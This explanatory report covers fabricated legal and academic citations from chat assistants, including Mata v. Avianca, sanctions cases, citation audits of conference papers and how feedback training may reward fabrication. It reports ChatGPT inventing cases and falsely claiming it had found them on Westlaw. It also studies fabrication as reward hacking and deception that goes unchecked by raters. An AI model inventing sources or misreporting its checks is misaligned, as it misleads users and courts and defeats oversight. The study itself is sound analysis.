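# Fabricated citations from chat assistants and the cost of checking them

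## Mata v. Avianca and how chat assistants are trained

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, a scholarly paper or a web page that does not exist. Chat assistants, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed questions in fluent prose, produce such references alongside genuine ones and in the same format. Engineers usually call them "hallucinations", a term that covers false or unsupported output of any kind. Anyone who looks up a fabricated citation will usually discover the problem within minutes, yet these citations keep getting past people whose job is to look things up. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, a personal injury suit in a New York federal court, in which two lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions no court had issued.

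### The case

On 27 August 2019, a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued in July 2020, learned that the airline had gone into bankruptcy that May, dropped the suit after it emerged, and filed again on 2 February 2022. Avianca asked the judge, P. Kevin Castel, to dismiss the new suit under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, which gives passengers two years from arrival to sue. Mata was about five months late. US bankruptcy law automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and his lawyers needed legal authority to argue that this halt had also paused the treaty's two-year limit.

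*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what happened next. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts. His firm's subscription to Fastcase, a legal database, gave him limited access to federal decisions. When he got nowhere there, he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be something like "a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and got general statements with no cases. He then asked for case law, then for specific federal holdings, then for "more cases", and ChatGPT produced some each time.

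Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. *Affirmation in Opposition* (LoDuca, 2023) relies mainly on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The brief includes a long quotation in which the appeals judges face the same legal problem as Mata's and decide it the way he wanted. LoDuca had read none of the cited decisions. He later testified that he had read the draft for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors.

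Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases, listing seven by name, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed an affidavit, which Schwartz had again written, with texts for eight and an admission that the ninth could not be found. The texts were excerpts, and their contents raised doubts. "Varghese" begins as a claim over one man's death and continues as another man's complaint that an airline had turned him away from an overbooked flight. "Petersen v. Iran Air" cites itself as precedent.

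Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and the answer was yes. Mondaq printed part of the exchange. When Schwartz asked for the source, ChatGPT produced an apology for earlier confusion and a claim that double-checking had located the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the big commercial legal databases. The case did not exist, so no search could have found it there. The timing of his questions is disputed. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the two filings and that the answer had misled him. In June he declared that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicions. Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

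On 22 June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the invented opinions. He punished them because the lawyers had stood by the opinions after their opponent and then the court had questioned the citations. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. At the hearing two weeks earlier, Schwartz had told him, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" (Fortune, 2023).

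In a separate opinion the same day, Castel (2023) dismissed the claim in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* as untimely. Castel followed earlier rulings that treat the two-year limit as a condition of having any right to sue, which a bankruptcy cannot pause. One of them, *Ireland v. AMR Corp.* (2014), had rejected the same argument that Mata's lawyers were making. Schwartz had therefore been asking ChatGPT for decisions of which few, if any, existed. A truthful answer would have disappointed him, because the reported cases go against that argument.

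### Two ways to check a citation

The brief failed in two different ways, and finding each failure took a different kind of work.

An existence check means looking up whether the cited source exists. The reference for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, points to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts. Castel found a different case there, *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. The docket number belonged to yet another case. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Most of these checks take minutes and none requires legal judgement.

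Schwartz did part of this check. He testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, that he knew of free websites where one can enter a citation and read the decision, and that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. His excuse was that the case might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to get. The excuse was a bad one, but an empty search result is weak evidence when a database has gaps. Finding a different case at the cited page is much stronger evidence, and looking there would have settled the question.

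A support check means reading the source to see whether it backs the claim. The brief cites *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. W. S. Ranch Co.*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, for the point that federal law generally decides how a bankruptcy stay affects a time limit. The case exists at the volume and page given, but it has nothing to do with bankruptcy stays. The justices held that a federal case should wait while New Mexico's courts interpreted their state's constitution. The brief also attributes a quotation about the purpose of the Montreal Convention to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, another real Supreme Court decision, but the quoted words do not appear there. A database search does not catch misdescribed citations like these, in which the source is real but the writer misstates or misquotes it.

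Castel found that, of all the genuine authorities in the brief, one supported the point LoDuca cited it for and another did so "in part". Partial results like this are typical of checking whether a case supports a point, while checking whether a case is at page 1339 gives a yes or no.

The distinction between the two failures is less clear for *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, about damages for a relative's death. The brief cites a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision of the same name, about bankruptcy, which does not exist. By the definition above it is a fabricated citation, but a hurried search by name would find the real case, so an existence check has to compare the court, year and page as well as the parties.

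Verification cost is the time, access and skill that a check takes for the person who must do it. In law, an existence check takes a few minutes and access to a database, while a support check takes the hours and training needed to read an opinion and see what it decides. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers ran both checks and never asked for their fees, and the court ran the search again.

### How a model becomes an assistant

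How companies build chat assistants helps explain why ChatGPT produced *Varghese*. OpenAI published its method some months before it launched ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that only continues text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

GPT-3 is a base model, meaning that its developers trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of internet text. Training adjusted the model's parameters, 175 billion numbers in the largest version, to improve those predictions. Given the beginning of a legal citation, the model will continue with something that looks like one, because citations follow a regular format of two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year. The prediction task includes no separate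 test for truth, so whether the result names a real case depends on whether training stored that case in the parameters.

Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This training uses the same prediction method as before, on a small and carefully chosen body of text. It gets the model to answer a question where the base model might have continued with three more questions.

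Writing answers is slow, and judging them is quicker. So the contractors, now acting as raters, received a prompt together with four to nine answers that the model had generated, and put the answers in order from best to worst. Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs at one sitting. From these rankings, over about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that the rater preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the rater put lower, training pushes down the quantity

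$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer is about 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Whether an answer is true affects this formula only to the extent that it affected the rater's ranking.

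Reward models predict human raters' choices fairly well, but far from perfectly. They were right about 70% of the time for raters whose data they had not been trained on. In a separate test, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last stage the raters are gone. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In simplified form, the quantity that the algorithm pushes up is

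$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same probability under the model that had only seen demonstrations. The second term is a leash. It charges the model for drifting away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how much. Without it, the model could wander into strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human judgement attached to any of them.

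The ranking, the reward model and the reinforcement learning together make up feedback training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. It took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked a message at random, generated alternatives to it and had the trainers rank them. It repeated the process several times.

### What a rater sees

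If Schwartz's request for federal holdings had come up in that ranking exercise, the four answers might have been a statement that no such decision is known, a general discussion of the treaty, and two answers that cited cases. One of those two might have cited *Varghese*, with its quotation directly on point.

The rater sees the text of all four. For *Varghese* that includes the parties, the volume and page, the court, the year and a paragraph of judicial prose. Schwartz later said he trusted the cases because of features like these, including captions, judges' names, and plausible facts and analysis. To see page 1339 of the Federal Reporter, the rater would have to leave the task, find a database and spend paid time there. To judge whether *Kaiser Steel* supports the sentence attached to it, the rater would also have to be able to read a Supreme Court opinion. Ouyang and colleagues recruited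 raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful content, which are sensible criteria but have little to do with legal research.

Raters were told to consider truthfulness and could flag an answer for hallucination. But the hallucination rate that Ouyang and colleagues report covers only closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, where everything in the answer should come from a text supplied with the prompt. Raters can check those answers against the text on the screen. GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time on these tasks and InstructGPT 21%, which is good evidence that feedback training can reduce invention where raters can see it. However, summaries, closed questions and extraction accounted for under 9% of the prompts used for the reward model, while open questions accounted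 for 12% and free generation for 46%. The other measure of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and it does not count invented references either.

The training priorities pushed in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training data and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Of the four imaginary answers, the one with *Varghese* looks the most helpful, while the honest one seems to offer little help.

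OpenAI listed among ChatGPT's limitations that during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". The Decoder quotes John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, as saying that feedback training relied on human approval, meaning "what's convincing, what sounds right". MIT Technology Review (2022) reported at ChatGPT's launch that a more cautious model often declines questions it would have answered correctly. OpenAI was already working on another model, WebGPT, that could look things up on the web and give its sources, and Schulman said that ChatGPT might gain that ability within months.

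A base model can produce a plausible citation before any rater has seen it, so feedback training could at most have made invented cases more or less frequent. Some raters may also have looked citations up. But under this set-up, a rater could reward *Varghese* without being careless, simply by judging what was on the screen. LoDuca was in much the same position when he read his colleague's draft for flow, except that opposing counsel had a motive to look the cases up, and nobody in a ranking exercise has that role.

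### Errors by the cost of checking

An assistant's errors vary in how hard they are to detect. Some are apparent from reading alone, as in the excerpt of "Varghese", where the plaintiff changes identity halfway through. Others can be found only by looking something up. The citation 925 F.3d 1339, for example, has no flaw that a reader could see without checking it. Some errors cannot be checked at all. If Schwartz had asked how much a New York jury would have awarded Mata for his knee, no one could have shown the figure to be wrong, because Castel dismissed the claim before any jury heard it.

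An error's place in this scheme depends on who checks it. A reference that a lawyer can check in two minutes may require a freelance rater to buy a subscription, and a program connected to a case database can look it up for almost nothing.

Known incidents are poor evidence of whether fabrications are most common among errors that take a paid look-up to find. They would be concentrated there even if assistants erred at the same rate everywhere, because readers discard the errors they notice without a look-up, and errors that nobody can check are never counted. The errors that surface, in court files or elsewhere, are those that one person missed and someone else's search exposed. A fair test has to generate many answers and check every reference, including the ones nobody complained about.

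Two explanations predict that fabrications really are concentrated among citations that are hard to check. The first is that raters missed most of the fabricated citations they could only have detected by looking them up, so feedback training did little to discourage such fabrications and may have encouraged them. The second is that sources that rarely appear in a model's training text are hard for it to learn and also tend to be harder to look up. Fabrication would then rise with the difficulty of checking, whatever the raters did, provided that training rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance. The first explanation predicts more fabrication for a famous source behind a paywall than for an obscure one that anybody can look up for free, and the second predicts the reverse.

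## Fabricated citations found in courts and journals, and who pays for checking

When Judge Castel fined Mata's lawyers in June 2023, fabricated cases in a court filing were unusual. In the third quarter of 2026, one researcher logged 376 decisions that dealt with AI-generated errors in filings, about four a day. Most information about the problem in courts comes from his list, so it matters how he compiles it.

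### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, started the list in April 2025. He was lecturing on the limits of language models in law and noticed that hardly anyone had data on fabricated authorities. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

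Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a court decision. He includes a decision when the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but he makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he calls a judgment call. The material is typically fake citations, but false quotations and misrepresented cases count too. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from such decisions and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations.

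Charlotin says he does not track all fake citations. If a lawyer withdraws a bad brief before the judge writes anything, or the parties settle, or nobody looks the case up, there is no decision for him to find. Not every entry records a punishment, and many record only a warning or an order to explain.

The total has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions as of 29 December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) found 1,545 there on 4 June. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, made its own tally of the file and counted 2,184 on 10 October. Robert gives 2,334 for 23 November.

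New cases, however, became less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better models and tools. Some of the decline may be due to delays in finding decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the total grew by 1,622 after 29 December. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, Charlotin did not find more than 200 older decisions until 2026, and he will presumably find more from the autumn later. A month earlier, Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, had reported falls in both the second and third quarters, so at least the direction held as more decisions came in.

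### Who files them

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, examined which lawyers were behind these filings. She downloaded Charlotin's US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved a lawyer, a paralegal or a federal defender. After she removed three misfiled entries, 114 remained, from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the court orders to see whose filing was at fault, then looked up the size of each law firm, sometimes guessing that a lawyer without a website worked alone.

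The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The plaintiff's side made the filing in 56% of cases and the defence in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. Half of those involved ChatGPT in some form, and six involved tools from Westlaw, which lawyers pay for reliable research.

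Nobody has compared the 90% with small firms' share of the profession. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up most of the list even if all lawyers were equally careless. There is reason to think they are overrepresented, because a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the draft and may have a limited database subscription, as Schwartz did, but the sample cannot show by how much.

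Pfefferkorn left out 160 US cases in which people represented themselves, and those outnumbered the lawyers' cases. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 self-represented litigants and 587 lawyer entries among 1,492 US cases. People without lawyers therefore account for about 60%, as they did a year earlier in a file less than a fifth the size. Looking up a case is harder for them than for a lawyer, because they may not know that free case databases exist or what a reporter citation means. They also have no professional duty to read what they cite.

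### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Steven Feldman had the training and the duty to check his citations, and the case he lost for his client shows who bears the costs of an unchecked brief. In December 2024 Flycatcher, a toy company, sued Affable Avenue and many other defendants in New York, alleging trademark infringement and the sale of stolen goods, among other things. On 20 June 2025 Feldman, Affable's lawyer, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the suit. A co-defendant, Top Experience Company, filed its own motion the same day. Although its lawyer, Joel MacMull, also wanted the suit dismissed, by 22 June he had gone through Feldman's brief and emailed him a list of at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

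Most of this account comes from Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Feldman told MacMull that he had collected some of the citations when he subscribed to Casetext, a legal research service. He said he could not verify them because he had cancelled his subscription "due to the prohibitive cost of maintaining access" after Thomson Reuters bought Casetext and merged it into Westlaw. He then asked MacMull to "run" the corrected draft. MacMull took this as a request to check Affable's citations for free and refused, then refused again when Feldman telephoned minutes later. Feldman also falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the errors. On 26 June, MacMull wrote to the judge himself.

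Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His answer arrived a day late, quoted *Fahrenheit 451* and discussed the scribes of the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal at length. It also attributed to Castel's opinion in *Mata* a passage that does not appear in it. Failla searched Google and found the words in a 2023 article about a lawyer's analysis of the case.

In August, while facing possible sanctions, Feldman submitted another brief. It cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" at 908 F.3d 49, a page that falls inside an opinion upholding a criminal conviction. He meant a 2021 New York decision with a different defendant, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter. He defended the new citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search showing a case with nearly the same name but a different volume, page and year. That case concerned credit reporting. As with *Zicherman* in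 the *Mata* brief, a search by name alone found a real case but did not show that the citation was correct.

Failla questioned Feldman under oath on 22 August 2025. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* quotes her description of his research method as "redolent of Rube Goldberg". He had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), Failla concluded that 14 of the 60 cases in the June brief did not exist. She gave little weight to the cost of databases because Feldman admitted he could use research tools through a bar library.

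On 5 February 2026 the judge struck Affable's submissions and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. To find bad faith, it was enough that Feldman knew his method would very probably produce false citations and kept using it, even if he did not know the cases were fake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable's remaining option is presumably a malpractice suit against him.

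### What the detection cost

On 9 October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered the citations. Feldman had given that side the "runaround" when it tried to collect directly, according to *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026). The request was for $43,086.59, with fees charged at $575 an hour. Failla accepted the rate and found the hours generally reasonable, but cut the fees (though not the expenses) by 10%, mainly because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. The $4,209 reduction implies $42,090 in fees, or about 73 hours, plus roughly $1,000 in expenses.

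The award comes to almost $2,800 for each of the fourteen fabricated cases. Looking up the citations costs far less. MacMull had his list within two days of the filing, and sixty existence checks would take three hours if each takes three minutes, or $1,725 at his rate. The award also covers the rest of his investigation and the time spent on the fee petition. So it is a reasonable estimate of what it costs an outsider to find fabricated citations and hold someone responsible for them, but a large overestimate of what Feldman would have spent to find them first. Other awards are of similar size. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found fake citations in their filing.

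The award does not cover the court's own time, which nobody reimburses. Failla wrote more than 30 pages about Feldman's conduct. Another federal judge, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied. She complained that her court in Laredo, Texas, one of the busiest in the country, had few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations". Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst of the Eastern District of New York wrote that five non-existent cases had forced him to research lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been deciding a routine procedural matter.

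National Law Review describes the fee order as an incentive for opposing counsel to police AI-generated filings. Failla called the investigation a service that saved the court substantial time, and said courts depend on lawyers to point out the other side's faulty citations. The incentive works only when the other side has a lawyer who can afford to do the work before being paid, and when the person at fault has money. Litigants without lawyers have no counsel to check the other side's citations, and they often lack the money to pay when they are at fault themselves.

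### Fabricated references in conference papers

Researchers also cite papers that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched for such citations instead of relying on complaints. It covers all 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). A program extracted the references from each PDF and compared their titles with a database of publications, allowing for small differences in wording. People then checked each unmatched reference against the PDF and searched the web for it. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not identify it.

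They found 295 papers with at least one fabricated citation. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Half of the affected papers came from a single meeting, EMNLP 2025, where they made up about 3.5% of the total. The method probably misses invented references whose titles resemble real ones. It could also count a real but obscure technical report as fabricated if the report has vanished from the web.

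The other count concerns NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, ran its citation checker over 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025. The checker flags references that it cannot confirm through web searches, academic databases or the paper's permanent identifier, and GPTZero's staff then checked each one by hand. They confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies how these 100 references fail. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such references, but it published each one in full with its reasons, so anyone can look them up.

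Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 papers. Reviewers at conferences like these are volunteers who judge whether the work is new and correct, and references are a small part of that. Assuming forty references per paper, the hundred fakes GPTZero found would be about one reference in 1,900, so a reviewer who looked up every reference in five papers would usually find no fakes. In Feldman's brief, nearly one cited case in four was fake, so spot-checking a handful would probably have exposed the problem.

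### Why the check gets skipped

Checking whether a cited case exists is easy. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (April 2026), Tricia Lindsay swore that she usually checked case names, docket numbers and reporter citations by hand against legal databases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein called that obviously false of the briefs in question, because a manual check of any of her fabricated citations would have "instantly" exposed it, and he fined her $2,500. His count of fabrications was generous to her. It left out real cases cited with a wrong page number or name, and even real cases whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

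Lawyers skip such an easy check partly because they supply the time and subscriptions, while the client, the other side and the court bear most of the loss from a bad citation. Sixty look-ups cost $1,725 at MacMull's rate. In Vaquill's tally, the median sum is $3,000 among the 158 of 587 US lawyer entries that record one. A lawyer who considers only a $3,000 fine would find the checking worthwhile only if they expected more than a 57% chance of being caught and fined. This crude calculation omits embarrassment, lost clients and the occasional disaster like Affable's, and many solo lawyers would value an hour at less than $575. It also assumes that the lawyer suspects a problem, and many of those in the database did not.

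Self-interest doesn't explain Feldman's behavior well. After June 2025 he knew that a judge was reading his citations, and he could use a library, yet he filed another fake citation. People skip the check because they believe that somebody or something else has done it. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and Feldman on three AI reviews. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000. Conference reviewers likewise assume that authors have read their own references.

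A federal judge in Mississippi issued a restraining order against a state law on the teaching of diversity. The order cited a nonexistent appellate decision, included made-up excerpts from the statute and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the false citation went out even though the judge had law clerks, full database access and no client to bill. The judge said that the draft should never have reached the docket but called the errors "clerical". On 22 October 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit took the case away from the judge and vacated the injunction that had followed, as Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes.

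Lawyers disagree about whether proper checking would use up the time an assistant saves. Pfefferkorn warns that legal AI tools may turn out to be "a source of unnecessary extra work for lawyers and the courts". Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that he has had to work around fabrications in his own work and still finds the gain in efficiency worth it. The two may have different checks in mind. Checking that the cases in a sixty-case brief exist takes an afternoon at most, much less time than writing the brief. Checking that the cases support the argument was already most of legal research, and Failla regards reading them as the baseline. A lawyer who reads the cases saves some searching and typing. Lawyers save much more time by not reading them, but that leaves the burden on people like MacMull.

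### Use, detection and model error in the same count

Charlotin's count is sometimes taken as a measure of how often AI tools fabricate citations. The number of decisions he records in a year is closer to a product of six things:

$$N = F \times a \times h \times s \times d \times w$$

$F$ is the number of filings, $a$ is the share that people draft with AI, and $h$ is the share of those drafts in which the tool invents something. Of the drafts with invented material, $s$ is the share that the filer submits without catching the error. Of those, $d$ is the share that an opponent or a judge notices, and $w$ is the share of noticed errors that a judge writes about and Charlotin finds. Only $h$ depends mainly on the model. If AI drafting doubles and opponents notice 50% more of the errors, $N$ triples with no change in any model.

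Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their detector with filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use is nearly certain. The calibrated figure covers only one county and one kind of document.

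Opponents have also had more reason to look for fabricated citations since courts began to award fees. Charlotin's effort has varied too. He was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, when he told Bloomberg Government that it was "starting to feel a bit too much". The decline in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. If more people are using AI to draft, then some other factor must have fallen, and Charlotin's explanation, better models and tools, is plausible. But the decline could also occur because lawyers have learned to check citations, or because judges no longer think fake ones are worth mentioning in their rulings. Controlled tests, which ask models for citations and look up every one, measure $h$ directly.

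*HalluCitation Matters* applies the same check to every conference paper in both years, so the increase from 0.28% to 2.59% cannot come from more people looking for fabricated citations. It could come from more authors using chat assistants, from the assistants fabricating more, or from authors taking less care. The first seems by far the most likely, since nothing suggests that assistants became nine times more likely to invent citations in a year.

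The number of known fabrications depends partly on who is checking. Law has thousands of known incidents, far more than computational linguistics, but a lawyer's opponent gains by exposing false citations in a brief, and a conference paper normally has no such opponent. The 295 papers had already passed review, and most would probably have gone unchallenged if nobody had scanned the proceedings. Lawyers' filings have had no comparable scan, so nobody knows how many fabricated cases remain in briefs that opponents never checked. Counts within law are biased in the same way. The United States supplies about two thirds of the entries partly because its court records are easy to get, as Charlotin acknowledges. Fabricated citations probably also outnumber misdescribed ones in LawDistrict's breakdown partly because they are quicker to prove.

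## The case that raters' unchecked approval rewarded fabrication

Raters don't have the motive to check citations that an opposing lawyer has. If most of them didn't check during feedback training, they approved invented citations as readily as real ones, and training on their ratings made both more common. This would partly explain why assistants fabricate citations.

### The argument in print

A rater who doesn't look up the citations may even prefer an invented decision to a real one, because the invented one can match the question exactly, while a real one contains only what the judges decided. *Varghese* fitted Schwartz's request better than any genuine case could.

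DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* (2025) blames raters' approval most bluntly. DeVilling argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so an assistant that lacks a reference invents the authors, the journal and the identifier, "because that's what raters reward". The paper is a philosophical essay without an experiment, and it goes too far in saying that truth "carries no gradient" in the reward, meaning that training never pushes towards it. InstructGPT invented material about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the source text was in front of the rater, so truth did affect the reward there.

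Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, offers a narrower version of this argument as a hypothesis to test. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Here the measure is whether an answer looks sourced, and a fabricated citation can satisfy it unless somebody checks. Naboulsi adds that checking is expensive enough that most training pipelines skip it, and explicitly does not claim that models deceive anyone strategically.

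Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came close to the same argument soon after ChatGPT appeared. His *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) defines deception as fooling the supervisor instead of doing the task, where fooling earns at least as much reward. The definition doesn't require intent, so an invented case that raters approve would qualify. But Steinhardt writes about fabricated facts in general, not citations, and he expects raters to heavily penalize any they catch. He concludes that models might rarely fabricate facts until they become very good at avoiding detection. For citations, that conclusion fails if raters don't look anything up, because even a model that is bad at deception would go undetected.

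### When guessing pays

A small calculation shows how much checking it would take to make fabrication a losing strategy. Take a question that asks for a source. The model can guess, or it can admit that it does not know. Let an answer whose citation the rater does not catch earn a reward of $g$, whether the citation is real or invented. Let a caught fabrication cost $L$, and let an admission of ignorance earn $a$, which is less than $g$. The guess turns out to be real with probability $p$. If it is a fabrication, the rater catches it with probability $d$, the detection rate. The average reward for guessing is then

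$$p\,g + (1-p)\big[(1-d)\,g - d\,L\big] = g - (1-p)\,d\,(g+L)$$

Guessing earns more than admitting ignorance when this exceeds $a$, that is, when

$$(1-p)\,d < \frac{g-a}{g+L}$$

The left side of the inequality is the chance that a guess is fabricated and the rater catches it. The right side depends only on how raters value the three outcomes. When the inequality holds, guesses score better than admissions. The reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers that score above average more likely, so it favors guesses even if the model calculates none of this.

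With $g=1$, $a=0.2$ and $L=1$, the limit is $0.8/2 = 0.4$. For a source the model has no chance of getting right ($p=0$), guessing has the higher expected reward as long as raters catch fewer than 40% of fabrications. If half its guesses are real, this holds until raters catch 80%. Above $p=0.6$, it holds even if they catch every fabrication, because the reward for real citations outweighs the penalty for fabricated ones. Below a detection rate of 0.4, guessing has the higher expected reward at every $p$, so even a model that could tell perfectly which sources it did not know would get more reward by inventing them.

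If a model guesses a citation correctly with probability $p$ and raters catch a fabrication with probability $d$, the share of its guesses that are rewarded fabrications is $(1-p)(1-d)$. That share is 9% if the model guesses right 90% of the time and raters catch 10% of its fabrications, and it is still 9% if those rates are swapped. If both rates are 10%, it is 81%. So ignorance or lax checking alone does limited harm, but together they make rewarded fabrication the normal result.

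The limit is sensitive to $a$. Steinhardt supposes that raters score answers from 1 to 7, giving a typical good answer 6, an uncaught deceptive one 6.5 and a caught one 1. Deception then scores higher on average than a good answer only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time, which means $d$ must be below $0.5/5.5$, about 0.09. The limit is this strict because the model could give a good honest answer instead. A model asked for a case that it has not stored, or that no court has decided, has no such answer to give. If raters gave an honest "I don't know" a 3, the limit would rise to $3.5/5.5$, and fabrication would score higher on average until raters caught about 64% of it.

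Raters may not have scored admissions of ignorance that badly. Steinhardt notes that early ChatGPT often wrongly claimed not to know the answer to a question, and he suspects that raters preferred heavy hedging to answers that contradicted their own views. Where they did, $a$ was high and the incentive to guess was weaker. At $a=0.7$, with the other values as before, a detection rate of 15% would be enough to stop the guessing. The whole explanation depends on the values of $a$ and $d$ for requests like Schwartz's, which nobody outside the companies knows.

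### What a look-up costs a rater

Suppose a rater compares two answers with eight citations each, and checking that a citation exists takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 32 minutes, which costs $10.67 at $20 an hour. Just reading and comparing the two answers might take five minutes, or $1.67.

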